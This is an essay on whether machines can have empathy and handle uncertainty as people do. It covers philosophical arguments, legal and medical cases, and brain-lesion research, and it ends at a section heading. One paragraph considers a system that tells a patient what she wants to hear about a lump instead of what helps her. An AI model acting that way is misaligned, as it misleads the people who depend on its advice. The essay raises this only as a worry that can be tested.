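# Empathy and the handling of uncertainty in human judgement, and whether machines can reproduce them

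## What the claim says and what its terms mean

People rely on judgement when no formula settles a decision. A judge needs it to set a sentence, and a doctor needs it to decide how much to tell a frightened patient at once. Many people hold that such judgement rests on two capacities that machines lack. One is empathy, which in ordinary speech covers understanding what other people feel, sharing it and caring about it. The other is having settled ways of acting when one does not know enough, such as waiting, asking somebody or leaving things alone. This view is at least fifty years old. Language models, the text-writing programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, have made it harder to assess because they can produce a tender letter of condolence or carefully hedged medical advice on request.

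In its strongest form, the claim is that people have two capacities that machines lack. When rules and records of past cases don't settle a decision, people can still sense what it will be like for the person it affects, and they usually notice when they don't know enough to judge and act cautiously. On this view, a machine may well give the right answer in familiar cases, but only because it has a huge record of what people with these capacities wrote and did. In a case unlike anything in that record, it will go wrong and be unable to detect that it has.

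That is several claims at once, and a reader can accept some and reject others. They come down to four questions:

- Do human decisions depend on these capacities?
- Do the capacities make decisions better?
- Do present machines have them?
- Could any machine have them?

A magistrate who is lenient with a defendant because he looks like her son is certainly relying on empathy, and is probably judging worse because of it. Present machines might lack a capacity only because nobody has built it in. A machine could also conceivably be scrupulous about what it does not know without caring about anyone, so whether machines can reproduce empathy and whether they can reproduce the handling of uncertainty may have different answers.

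### Who makes the claim

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of the claim in a 1976 book. He came to it through ELIZA, a program he had written in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. ELIZA scanned each typed sentence for keywords and turned the sentence into a question, so a user who complained about "everybody" might get a question about whom in particular they meant. Users still confided in it, and the speed and depth of their attachment startled Weizenbaum, as Berry recounts in *The Limits of Computation* (2023). He was more shocked that a practising psychiatrist wanted to hand over part of the work to such programs, because he had taken it for granted that therapists help partly through empathy.

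Weizenbaum accepted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right, but he objected, in a passage that Berry quotes, that they do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his answer to a hostile review by one of the founders of AI research, he wrote that he saw no way to put a ceiling on a computer's intelligence. He argued that because a computer does not grow up as people do, its intelligence must stay alien to some human affairs. The book also draws a weaker conclusion, which Angus quotes in *Wisdom and Machines* (1979), that since nobody *now* knows how to make computers wise, nobody ought *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom. A ban for that reason would lapse if somebody found a way to make them wise, while a ban because the basis is "necessarily"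 unacceptable would remain. People who make the claim today still differ over which of the two they mean.

In the US Supreme Court's *2023 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2023), Chief Justice John Roberts defended the role of human judges. Cameras can replace line judges in tennis, he wrote, because the ball either hit the line or did not, whereas the law has grey areas. A judge at sentencing assesses whether a defendant's words are sincere, and a shaking hand or a break in eye contact can matter a great deal. Appeal judges face open questions about how the law should develop, which he thought AI could inform but not decide. Eric Posner has since tested language models on an appeal that real judges had also considered. Roberts supports his point about sincerity by observing that most people trust humans more than machines to read such signs, but judges could have that trust and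 still read the signs badly.

The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch makes the claim about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each attack. Its report *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that such weapons would lack both the empathy that makes most people resist killing and the judgement to assess unforeseen circumstances. It concedes that they would also not act out of fear or anger. The dispute extends to the wording of military rules. *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), also from Human Rights Watch, says that a US Defense Department memo of January 2026 apparently dropped a requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

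The most sweeping version of the claim is religious. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence from two Vatican departments, states that "no AI application can genuinely experience empathy", because an emotion is a way in which a whole person, body included, relates to the world. It also quotes Pope Francis as saying that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, while human beings can decide in their hearts. Weizenbaum had drawn much the same contrast with the terms reversed. According to the summary of his book in Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a programmer can reduce deciding to computation, but choosing takes judgement.

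Andrew Likierman, a former dean of London Business School, defines judgement as combining knowledge and experience with personal qualities to form an opinion or make a decision. In London Business School's *Why human judgement is essential in the age of AI*, he argues that AI lacks context, ethics and empathy, even if it can simulate them. He also insists that judgement is a process people develop with practice, not a mystical gift. That is sensible advice for managers, but it weakens the claim a little, because a machine might also be able to learn a process that people learn.

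Angus complained that Weizenbaum never says what judgement is, except that it is not calculation. The complaint applies fairly widely, and meeting it requires saying exactly what empathy and the handling of uncertainty are.

### The parts of empathy

Suppose a woman standing on a crowded train turns pale and grips the rail. One passenger works out that she is about to faint but feels little about it. He has *cognitive empathy*, which is working out what another person thinks or feels, without necessarily sharing it. A second passenger feels his own stomach turn at the sight of her and looks out of the window until it stops. He has *affective empathy*, which is feeling something of what another person feels, but he does not help her. A third has no clear idea what is wrong and does not feel queasy herself, but she wants the woman to be all right and gives up her seat. She has *empathic concern*,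 which is caring about another person's welfare and being moved to act on it. A pickpocket in the same carriage may have better cognitive empathy than any of them and use it to steal.

People who say that machines lack empathy mean different parts of it. Roberts's judge, watching for sincerity, needs cognitive empathy. Human Rights Watch relies on the soldier who cannot bring himself to shoot, and he needs empathic concern, perhaps with some shared feeling behind it. The Vatican writers mean something felt and bodily. Showing that a machine reads faces well would be directly relevant to the first of these but barely relevant to the other two.

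In *Empathy in the Age of AI*, the paediatrician and bioethicist John Lantos divides empathy differently, into four components: affective empathy; cognitive empathy; "communicative" empathy, which means expressing one's understanding so that the other person can tell; and "moral" empathy, which means letting the other person's own view of their suffering change how one responds. Moral empathy is close to empathic concern but requires more. Communicative empathy is a skill of expression, and Lantos thinks it is the only component that the usual empathy ratings measure. In his view, a well-trained language model is highly skilled at communicative empathy but has no moral engagement at all.

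### Not knowing enough

Different kinds of uncertainty call for different handling. *Risk* means knowing the probabilities but not the outcome. A £10 bet on red at a European roulette wheel wins on 18 pockets out of 37 and pays back £20, so on average it returns 20 × 18/37, or about £9.73. *Ambiguity* means not knowing the probabilities either. If a stranger offers a bet on a coin that he has visibly bent, one can't calculate the average return this way but still has to accept or refuse. Many people who would accept a bet with known odds refuse this one. Economists call this preference for known odds *ambiguity aversion*, and Daniel Ellsberg made it famous with the example of an urn holding coloured balls in unknown proportions.

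*Indecision* means declining to rank the options, either because they seem equal or because one cannot compare them. It can occur even when a person has all the facts. For example, someone with two job offers, one better paid and one nearer an ailing parent, may decline to put either first. A rough test of which kind of indecision this is would be to raise the better-paid job's salary by £200 a year. If the offers had seemed exactly equal, the person should now prefer that job. If they still cannot choose, it is more likely that they cannot compare salary with closeness to a parent on a single scale.

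*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them; if it rains on only forty, the forecaster is overconfident. Formally, calibration is perfect when P(correct | stated confidence *p*) = *p* for every value of *p*. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. In a town where it rains three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is very well calibrated over the long run, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

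A person's *default under uncertainty* is what they actually do when unsure. Common defaults are to wait, look for more information, ask someone who knows better, leave things as they are, follow the usual rule or the last similar case, pick the option that is easiest to undo, guard against the worst outcome, or toss a coin. Institutions write some of these down. For example, a criminal court acquits if it has reasonable doubt, and an appeal court mostly leaves a trial judge's discretionary ruling alone unless the judge abused that discretion. Roberts gives this kind of review as an example of a distinctively human function, although its deference is itself a rule.

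Recognising when to use a default is harder than having one. Railway engineers build signals that go to danger when the current fails, but this doesn't make the signals prudent. Likierman is describing this kind of recognition when he talks of telling whether a situation mirrors past experience or demands a fresh approach, and Human Rights Watch doubts that a weapon could do this on a chaotic battlefield. In language models, the behaviour to look for is *abstention*, declining to answer or act for lack of grounds. A model that abstains at random, or whenever a question contains an alarming word, has a default but doesn't recognise when to use it.

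### How a language model learns to sound caring or unsure

Developers train a language model in stages. They start with a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and feed it a huge amount of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of what actually came next. The text includes condolence letters, advice columns, and doctors explaining that it is too early to tell. After a sentence about a father's death, the words "I'm so sorry" are very likely, and the network learns to give them a high probability. Next comes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, here mostly of an assistant replying helpfully. Developers then have people, or other models in their place, score competing replies, and they adjust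 the network towards the kind that scores well. If the scorers favour warmth and a modest amount of doubt, the model's replies will show more of both. Developers also train many recent models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

So a model's kind words can be adequately explained without mentioning kindness. In Lantos's version of this explanation, the model has learned the form of empathy from millions of human conversations. Likewise, a model may write "I'm not certain" because careful people write it in that sort of paragraph, whether or not the answer that follows is likely to be wrong.

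There may be something behind a language model's words. Keeping track of a person's grief helps predict what they will write next, and training rewards whatever improves prediction. Weizenbaum could easily settle the question for ELIZA because he had written its rules and could explain that there was not much behind its words. Nobody writes the rules inside a language model, so its developers have to investigate the finished network much as anyone else would.

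### Three standards of replication

People who argue over whether machines "have" these capacities often misunderstand each other, because "have" can imply a low standard or a very high one.

The weakest version of the claim is *output imitation*: a machine produces what an empathic or cautious person would produce, by whatever process. Behaviour is enough evidence for this. Researchers can show people replies without revealing who wrote them, put the same dilemmas to humans and models, or compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. The Vatican objects to such tests, including the Turing test, because they grade a response regardless of how the machine arrived at it. The tests also have a practical limit, since they cover only the cases they include and the strong form of the claim is about other cases.

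*Functional replication* means that a model has internal states that serve the same function as empathy or felt uncertainty does in people, whether or not anyone experiences them. For empathy, this could be a state that becomes stronger when a user is in distress and changes the practical advice the model gives, even when nobody has asked for comfort. For uncertainty, it would be a signal that tracks how likely the model is to be wrong and leads it to ask or abstain. The evidence has to come largely from inside the network. Finding activity that correlates with distress is not enough, since a network may carry information that it never uses. A better test is *steering*, in which researchers change the internal activity along a chosen direction and see whether the behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. Good conduct in situations far from the training examples is also some evidence.

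The last term, *experiential replication*, means having the feeling itself. There is no agreed test for it. A model's own reports provide almost no evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who had them and could produce the same sentences with or without an inner life. Researchers can instead take a theory of what feeling requires (a living body, for instance) and check whether the machine meets those requirements, but the answer is only as secure as the theory.

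A system would not need to feel anything to meet most of the practical worries. If it could reliably tell whether people were sincere, and reliably stopped when a case was beyond its competence, Roberts's point about sentencing would lose much of its force. Other objections would remain. Human Rights Watch maintains that even a weapon that never made a mistake would violate human dignity, because whoever takes a life must understand what its loss means, and the organisation does not believe a machine could. Weizenbaum feared, as he put it to McCarthy, that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, an objection that applies whatever happens inside the machine.

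## Philosophical arguments about whether a machine could have empathy or judgement

### Feeling as a way of finding out

Jodi Halpern, a psychiatrist and philosopher, thinks doctors need empathy to gather information as well as to be kind. Lantos summarises her account as "emotional reasoning", a disciplined use of imagination that draws on medical knowledge and careful listening. Suppose a patient says her headache keeps coming back, and sounds more anxious than her words warrant. A doctor who notices the anxiety may imagine what the headache means to her and ask a question that leads her to mention her father's brain tumour, which the doctor might otherwise never hear about.

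Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, build on this account to argue that no machine could be empathic in medicine. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Clinical empathy is imagining how a particular moment feels to a particular patient. Resonance guides it, which means that the patient's shifting emotions stir the doctor's own.
2. People don't reach resonance by inference. Nobody notices that their own head droops when they are sad and then concludes that a patient with a drooping head must be sad too.
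3. A machine can only infer. It represents a hypothetical patient and applies rules to the data about the real one.
4. So a machine cannot have clinical empathy, however good the technology becomes.

They add that this kind of empathy helps doctors treat patients. Patients tell more of their history to a doctor who seems attuned to them. Patients don't follow about half of medical recommendations, but they are more likely to follow the advice of a doctor they trust, which often means one who seems worried when they describe something worrying.

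The claim that machines can only infer fits a program made of explicit rules better than a language model. A trained network can respond to an anxious phrase even if nobody wrote a rule for it, and without first comparing the phrase with any state of its own. This is hardly enough to count as resonance, but the use of explicit rules cannot be what separates the network's response from resonance.

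The three authors argue that giving empathy takes attention that follows the patient's emotional shifts, guided by an intention to help. The person who receives empathy has to feel something, they write, but the giver needs no "qualitative states", meaning states that there is something it is like to be in. They think AI lacks the intention to help, so even when its replies match an empathic doctor's, they are right only by accident. In their view, a conscious machine would have the same defect.

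It is odd to call a system's behaviour an "accident" when developers have trained it at length to respond well to distress, but a related worry is reasonable. Training rewards replies that people like, and these are usually also the replies that help. The two can differ when a patient badly wants to hear that a lump is nothing. If the system tells her what she would like to hear, its earlier helpfulness was accidental in a sense that should bother her. One can test for this by giving a system cases in which the pleasing reply is not the helpful one. This turns an objection in principle into a question about whether a given system tracks what helps people or what pleases them, and so into a question about functional replication.

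The authors also have an ethical objection that doesn't depend on these arguments. Simulated empathy deceives a patient who believes it is real, and they expect its medical benefits to shrink if she knows it is simulated, though they admit this needs testing. They would accept a "smart journal" that gives people feedback on their feelings, as long as nobody calls it empathy. In their view, that label could lead patients to expect less from human staff, which health systems short of money would welcome.

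Health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, according to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, a 2026 review protocol. This definition does not require even human staff to feel anything themselves, and an AI system could plausibly meet it. *Why care resists coding*, also from 2026, makes the case against machines more cautiously. It attributes their limits to how developers typically build and deploy current systems, which have no first-person experience and are not accountable for their actions as clinicians must be. Like Weizenbaum's argument from what nobody *now* knows, this one would no longer hold if the systems changed enough.

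### Whether feeling needs a living body

Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, makes everything depend on feeling:

1. Only a being that can suffer and enjoy can fully appreciate what its actions do to others.
2. Only a being with a central nervous system, joined to a living body, can suffer and enjoy.
3. Nobody can manufacture or simulate a central nervous system. It has to grow.
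4. So no machine can develop a dependable ethics, however intelligent it is.

He thinks consciousness would not help. But he defines consciousness as self-awareness and the ability to plan, choose and learn, and a being might have all of those without feeling anything.

Stewart is most persuasive when he describes fear, in which the heart speeds up, the pupils widen and blood moves from the organs to the muscles. A machine with no heart or blood has no such experience. If experiential replication means having *human* fear, pounding heart included, he is right almost by definition. But it is a much stronger claim that nothing built differently from a human could have feelings of its own.

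His case for that relies partly on complexity. One side of a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, contains about a thousand distinct proteins, and he quotes an estimate that analysing all their possible interactions would take 2,000 years. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a nervous system molecule by molecule. But an artificial heart pumps blood without copying any of the proteins in heart muscle, and we can't tell from the number of proteins in a synapse whether a machine could likewise feel without copying them.

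He borrows a better argument from Jordan Wales. In principle, a person with a pencil and enough time could simulate an entire brain in a notebook, but the notebook would not be conscious, just as a flight simulation does not fly. Some simulations, however, do what they simulate, as when a simulated adding machine adds. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, whom Montemayor and colleagues cite, holds that simulated intelligence may be intelligence but simulated emotion cannot be emotion. Her distinction states the disagreement clearly but gives neither side a reason to change its view.

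Stewart and Montemayor's group both compare empathic machines to psychopaths, who can read other people well and mimic concern without feeling it. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Psychopaths have a central nervous system, so having one is not sufficient for empathy. They are also dangerous partly because they want things for themselves and other people are in the way. Lack of feeling removes a restraint on harming others, but it doesn't supply a motive. A machine without feelings might have harmful aims, and if it does, people should worry about the aims. Stewart also fears that a self-modifying machine could drop its ethics in one processing cycle, but that is a reasonable fear about any system that can rewrite itself, with or without feelings.

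### The functionalist reply

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it and how it affects other states and behaviour. For example, another person's distress triggers empathic concern, which draws attention to that person and changes one's plans, sometimes at the expense of other things one wants. The concern persists when nobody is watching and eases when the person is all right. If something inside a machine played the same role, a functionalist would say the machine was concerned, much as a debt is still a debt after the bank moves its records from paper to a computer.

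The philosopher Ned Block objected with a thought experiment in which the people of China imitate a brain, each playing one neuron and signalling to the others by radio. Even with every neuron's role filled, it is hard to believe that China as a whole would have a headache.

Block's example casts doubt on whether filling the roles is enough for *feeling*, but it doesn't show that the roles are unfilled. The functionalist reply therefore makes a good case that functional replication is possible, but its case for experiential replication is convincing only to people who already think a feeling is nothing more than its role. This is nearly enough to answer Montemayor and colleagues, because they describe the giver's empathy in terms of attention and motive, both of which are roles, but it leaves the disagreement with Stewart unresolved.

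This gives no reason to think that present systems feel concern, because saying caring things is only a small part of the role of concern, and an actor can say them without feeling concern.

### Attention that costs something

Anat Perry, a psychologist, has an argument that bypasses the dispute about feeling. She put it briefly in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), and she and her co-authors, Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, set it out at more length:

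1. People value empathy partly for what it shows, which is that someone with limited time and energy chose to spend some of it on them.
2. A language model has no such limits, and would respond as warmly to anyone else.
3. So a model's warmth cannot show a person that they matter to it.

The conclusion is about what empathy is worth to the person who receives it. A friend may spend the night in a hospital chair, mostly bored, and say nothing very comforting in the morning, but she has still shown the patient something that a beautifully worded message from a stranger would not. Perry's experiments suggest that people respond this way. The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026), an account of a lecture by Perry, reports that people valued AI-written replies less when they believed a machine had written them. The difference was largest when the reply offered support and very small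 when it just named their feelings.

Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply to Perry that a parent's empathy benefits a child whether or not the child recognises it. That is true, but this benefit differs from that of receiving a signal, which a person has to notice. The paper also cites an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more willing to hug a member of another group. Tagesson and Stenseke argue that the people hugged would surely not think less of the hugs if they found out why the huggers were more willing. That is probably right, but the huggers still gave up a moment of their time and could have walked past.

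Their best suggestion is a system tuned to one person, which would treat that person as more important than anyone else. This answers the complaint that a model would be equally warm to anybody. Being built to favour that person doesn't disqualify the system, since a mother doesn't choose her child from a list of candidates either. But a mother gives things up for her child, and a system that exists only to serve one user has nothing to give up. Some researchers propose building machines that have something to lose, which would address this more directly. As things stand, a machine could have real feelings, and so meet even the experiential standard, but still fail Perry's test because its attention involves no sacrifice.

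M. J. Crockett, also a psychologist, makes a related argument from Buddhist practice in *What AI Can’t Know* (2026). Crockett describes lying in the grass under aspen trees with the Zen teacher Joan Halifax, a few days before Halifax had heart surgery, and observes that nobody can do this with a chatbot. Crockett argues that developers who hope to make AI good by training it on Buddhist ethics misunderstand what ethical wisdom is. It is embodied and relational, people cultivate it in one another's company, and part of it is giving up the hope of perfect right answers. In Crockett's view, a body of texts contains none of this, so nobody can program compassion.

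The claim that wisdom is relational may mean that people *acquire* wisdom through relationships. That is very likely true, but machines might acquire the same capacity another way. The claim may instead mean that wisdom partly *consists* in standing in certain relationships, in which case reading every sutra could not supply it, just as reading a couple's letters does not make someone married. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, a paper in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues similarly that patients may justifiably expect mutual recognition between themselves and whoever treats them, and that this is more basic than empathy. If wisdom does partly consist in relationships, Crockett's conclusion holds for any machine that nobody counts as a fellow member of the relationship. But the conclusion is then narrower, and leaves open how well such a machine might advise a stranger.

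### Predicting a ruling and giving one

For Chief Justice Roberts, a judge has to notice details such as a shaking hand. The legal philosopher Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi opposes AI judges on grounds that would remain even if machines could notice every such detail. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues that a machine's rulings would be defective even if they matched those of a good human judge word for word.

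He imagines a Martian so good at physics that it can work out, from the positions of particles, exactly what ink a human judge's printer would have put on the page. A "syntax monster" does the same from statistical patterns in earlier texts. Each of them rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian's honest answer is about particles and the monster's is about patterns of words. Neither is even the right *kind* of answer, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and go home. The argument behind the story is this:

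1. A legal ruling must rest on a reason that could at least hope to justify it.
2. An AI system's rulings rest on correlations.
3. A correlation, like a physical cause, cannot even hope to justify a ruling.
4. So an AI system's rulings lack something that legal rulings need, even when every word is correct.

He deliberately sets a low standard. A human judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule meets it, because saying "there is a rule" is an attempt at justification. An economist's forecast doesn't have to meet it, so the monster could already take over economic forecasting.

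Eugene Volokh, a law professor, holds that an AI judge need only give persuasive reasons for its decision, and need not explain how it reached it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that reasons added after a decision are not the reasons it was made. This matters most where the law leaves several outcomes defensible, since an outcome is then right partly because a court reached it by weighing reasons. A human could review every ruling afresh and give real reasons for it, but that would make the machine redundant.

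In practice, stated reasons do sometimes differ from actual ones. DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, cites a finding that GPT-4 often gave flawed clinical rationales for correct answers. DeVita also says that people often rationalise their decisions after making them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to disqualify only machines. Ebrahimi Afrouzi finds juries the hardest case because they give no reasons. He suggests that jurors mostly decide questions of fact, which do not need this kind of justification, and accepts that there might then be no objection to an AI juror either.

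The weak point is the claim about correlations. Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers the objection that a human judge's rulings come from firing neurons, which justify nothing either. He answers that neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, while the judge's reasoning belongs to a higher level of description. But a defender of AI judges can use the same distinction. Saying that a network learned from statistical patterns describes its training. It doesn't settle whether the network represents a rule and applies it to Tom in getting from the facts to the ruling. Applying the rule would often be the most reliable way to predict a judge who applies it. If the network applied the rule, "because there is a rule" would be a true answer to Tom's question.

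Ebrahimi Afrouzi rules out the possibility because he holds that such systems only ever predict what people would regard as correct. This is a fairly good description of his own example, a content filter trained on moderators' past decisions. It is a worse description of a model trained on problems with checkable answers, because that training rewards the correct answer whether or not any person would have given it.

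He fully concedes that machines could imitate a judge's output, and says his argument would apply even to conscious machines. He denies functional replication, meaning that reasons play the same role in a machine as they do in a judge. Researchers could test that for a particular model by steering its representation of the rule and checking whether the ruling changes.

DeVita argues instead that machines cannot properly make high-stakes decisions because they lack the necessary knowledge. Such decisions combine facts with a view of what one owes to the people involved. Knowing what one owes them takes "relational moral knowledge", which comes from living among people, as machines do not. DeVita's example is an emergency department after a motorway pile-up, with more casualties than staff, where doctors keep revising their priorities as new facts and obligations come up.

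The objection DeVita takes most seriously comes from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg, who think that enough of the right training could produce the same decisions. Their example is deciding who should receive a donated kidney. Surveys would establish which features people find morally relevant, such as medical compatibility and time on the waiting list. Developers would remove the influence of features such as race, add some ethical rules, and train a system on the result.

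DeVita argues that good moral judgement sometimes involves breaking its own rules in new situations, so past judgements are a poor guide to it. DeVita also argues that what most people in a data set would choose may not be right, that people disagree about how to weigh health against time spent waiting, and that they even choose differently when they know their choices will train an AI.

Some of these problems also apply to humans. A hospital committee has to weigh health against waiting time too, and it has no neutral way to set the weights. Language models learn from human text and pick up plenty of human inconsistency, so DeVita's doubt that anyone could program flexible rule-breaking into an ideally rational machine doesn't apply to them. The point about new situations is more serious because it is the strong form of the claim that machines lack judgement. The argument from relational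 knowledge gives a reason to expect machines to fail in such situations, but it can't show that failure is inevitable, and DeVita accepts that philosophical argument alone can't settle the question.

### Whether the lack would matter

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that a machine without real empathy would be missing something important. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), set aside whether AI can be empathic and ask how its expressions of empathy affect the people who receive them. People often disclose more to a machine because they worry less about being judged, and they feel as good afterwards as if they had told a person. In the authors' own informal trials, which covered only ChatGPT, it did not tire, did not hold back from strangers, responded equally to different ethnic and religious groups, and refused to unfairly favour the person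 it was sympathising with. The authors treat the long-term effects as unknown. They worry that people will get used to tireless sympathy and find their friends inadequate, or that a machine will sympathise with someone's plan to exploit a partner.

This is only a defence of output imitation. It conflicts with Halpern's position less than one might expect, because she also attributes the medical benefits to what the patient perceives. The two positions differ on honesty. Inzlicht and colleagues insist that users must know they are talking to a machine, so the benefit depends on how people react to knowing this.

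The value of imitating empathy's output also depends on the job. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) contrasts an AI care assistant with mental health therapy and long-term treatment for chronic illness, where feeling cared for is associated with better health. Like Lantos, Jason D'Cruz, one of Inzlicht's co-authors, doubts that empathy ratings measure more than skill of expression. In a comment on an online essay, D'Cruz points out that language models would probably also do well at writing a letter full of bitter envy, but nobody would conclude that they were better than people at feeling envy.

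Paul Bloom, another co-author, has gone further and argued that affective empathy is a bad guide even in people. In *Against Empathy* (2016), he compares it to a spotlight that picks out one person, usually someone nearby or similar to oneself, and leaves everyone else in the dark. Good moral decisions often depend on how many people are affected and on the interests of strangers, which this kind of empathy misses. People can also want others to do well, and act on it, without sharing their pain. If Bloom is right, a machine that feels nothing of what others feel may avoid a source of error, such as a judge's leniency towards a defendant who looks like his son.

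Bloom's argument is strong when someone has to divide help among many people, as in allocating kidneys. It is much weaker at the bedside, where Halpern's doctor is trying to understand a single patient and empathy's focus on one person is useful. Bloom also wants decision-makers to have compassion guided by reason, which is close to empathic concern, so his argument does not support using a machine that has no concern for anyone. It also depends on the factual assumption that concern can exist and last in someone with little affective empathy.

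### Doubt without feeling

Calibration, at least, seems to need no feeling, since a weather-forecasting program can achieve it. This counts against a parallel argument that a machine cannot handle uncertainty because it cannot *feel* unsure.

Nor does turning doubt into caution obviously take a feeling. Suppose that acting correctly is worth *B*, acting wrongly costs *L*, and asking someone who knows costs *c* but always leads to the right action. If *p* is the chance of being right unaided, acting at once is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and asking first is worth *B* − *c*. Acting at once is better only when

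(1 − *p*)(*B* + *L*) < *c*.

With *B* = 10, *L* = 90 and *c* = 5, one should ask unless the chance of error is below 5%. A machine that represents its uncertainty as a number can follow this rule without feeling uneasy.

MacCleery (2026), in *There Are No Machines of Loving Grace Without People*, argues that judgement requires feeling. She draws on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients with damage to a brain region involved in emotion could analyse their options but could not settle on a good one. On this account, people imagine each outcome and their bodily responses steer the choice. A feeling that something is badly wrong can stop a person from acting even when they have no argument against it.

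Felt doubt seems to add two things to a numerical estimate of uncertainty. A person can feel it before knowing what the doubt is about, whereas the rule above needs values for *p* and *L*, which nobody has under ambiguity. It is also hard to ignore. But a functionalist can describe both without mentioning feeling, as a signal that a case is unfamiliar and a halt that is difficult to override. MacCleery's main example fits this description. In February 2026 an American missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killed at least 168 people, apparently because an intelligence agency still listed the building as part of the naval base next door. A wall had separated the two since 2016. A sense of dread might have made somebody check, but so might a system that flagged old records and refused to proceed on them.

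Functional replication would therefore give people most of what they want in the handling of uncertainty. A patient may well want her doctor to care about her. She also wants the doctor to get a second opinion when a scan is unclear, but it matters less to her whether a feeling of unease prompted it. The two wishes overlap when she takes the doctor's visible worry as a sign that the doctor cares about her, and in that case Halpern's and Perry's arguments apply again.

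A machine's confidence estimates can be tested for calibration only if there is some way to find out which answers were right. A rain forecast can be checked against the weather, but no later event reveals whether it was right to tell a frightened woman everything on Tuesday instead of waiting for her sister to arrive. If a machine reported 70% confidence in that decision, nobody could score the number, and a doctor's claim to be fairly sure would be no easier to check.

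## Studies of brain injury and of people with little empathy

A tumour, a burst blood vessel or a blow to the head can reduce a person's capacity for emotion. If human judgement depends on feeling, as MacCleery argued from Damasio's work, such people's decisions should get worse in a way that poor memory or low intelligence doesn't explain.

A man known as EVR seemed to fit this description exactly. He had been prudent and responsible until he was 35, when surgery to remove a brain tumour damaged both sides of his *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that he then lost work because he was unreliable, went bankrupt in a new business, saw his marriage end, had a brief relationship with a disreputable partner and had to move in with his parents. But he did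 as well as other people or better on nearly every standard test of intelligence, language and attention. Other patients with damage in the same place, called frontal patients here, have shown similar changes, along with blunted emotion and little insight into their own condition.

### Damasio's explanation

Damasio, who had described EVR's case with a colleague in 1985, went on to propose the *somatic marker hypothesis*, named after the Greek word for body. As Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, explain it, the idea is roughly this:

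1. Someone makes a choice that turns out well or badly, and their body responds. Their heart may speed up, for instance, or their palms may sweat.
2. The brain links the response to that kind of choice. This link is the somatic marker.
3. When a similar choice comes up, merely thinking of an option brings back some of the response. A real snake sets off fear through the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. Reacting to the *thought* of a snake also takes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.
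4. The response marks each option as good or bad, and the person seriously considers only the good ones.

On this account, EVR could still reason about a business venture, but the thought of a foolish one no longer put him off.

Even if Damasio is right, a marker might guide a decision without the person feeling anything. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* (Verweij, Senior and colleagues, 2015) explains that neuroscientists distinguish an emotion, in which the brain works out how good or bad something is, from a feeling, which is an emotion strong enough for the person to notice. Damasio's hypothesis therefore gives more support to the view that good judgement needs something that does the job of emotion than to the view that it needs the experience of emotion.

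### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa tested the hypothesis with a card game. A player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, and some also lose it. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, list the amounts for the first ten cards of each deck:

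| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 once | −$250 |
| C | $50 | $50 five times | +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250 once | +$250 |

Ten cards from deck A pay $1,000 but carry $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. Deck B has the same totals, but the whole penalty falls on one card. Decks C and D pay half as much, but their penalties total only $250 per ten cards, so the player gains $250.

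The player starts with a loan of $2,000. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (Chiu and Lin, 2007) reprints the standard instructions, in which the experimenter says that some decks are worse than others and that the player can win by avoiding the worst. The experimenter does not say which decks these are or when the game will end. So the player begins under ambiguity and can learn the odds only by drawing cards and sometimes losing.

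At first, healthy players and frontal patients both preferred decks A and B, which had bigger wins. The healthy players gradually moved to C and D. They also began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck, which the experimenters detected by measuring how well their skin conducted electricity. The frontal patients kept drawing from the bad decks and showed no such change in their skin. Bechara's team concluded that in normal people "nonconscious biases guide behavior before conscious knowledge does". A later study of 344 patients with brain damage, which Schneider and Koenigs describe, also linked poor play most strongly to damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

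### What the players knew

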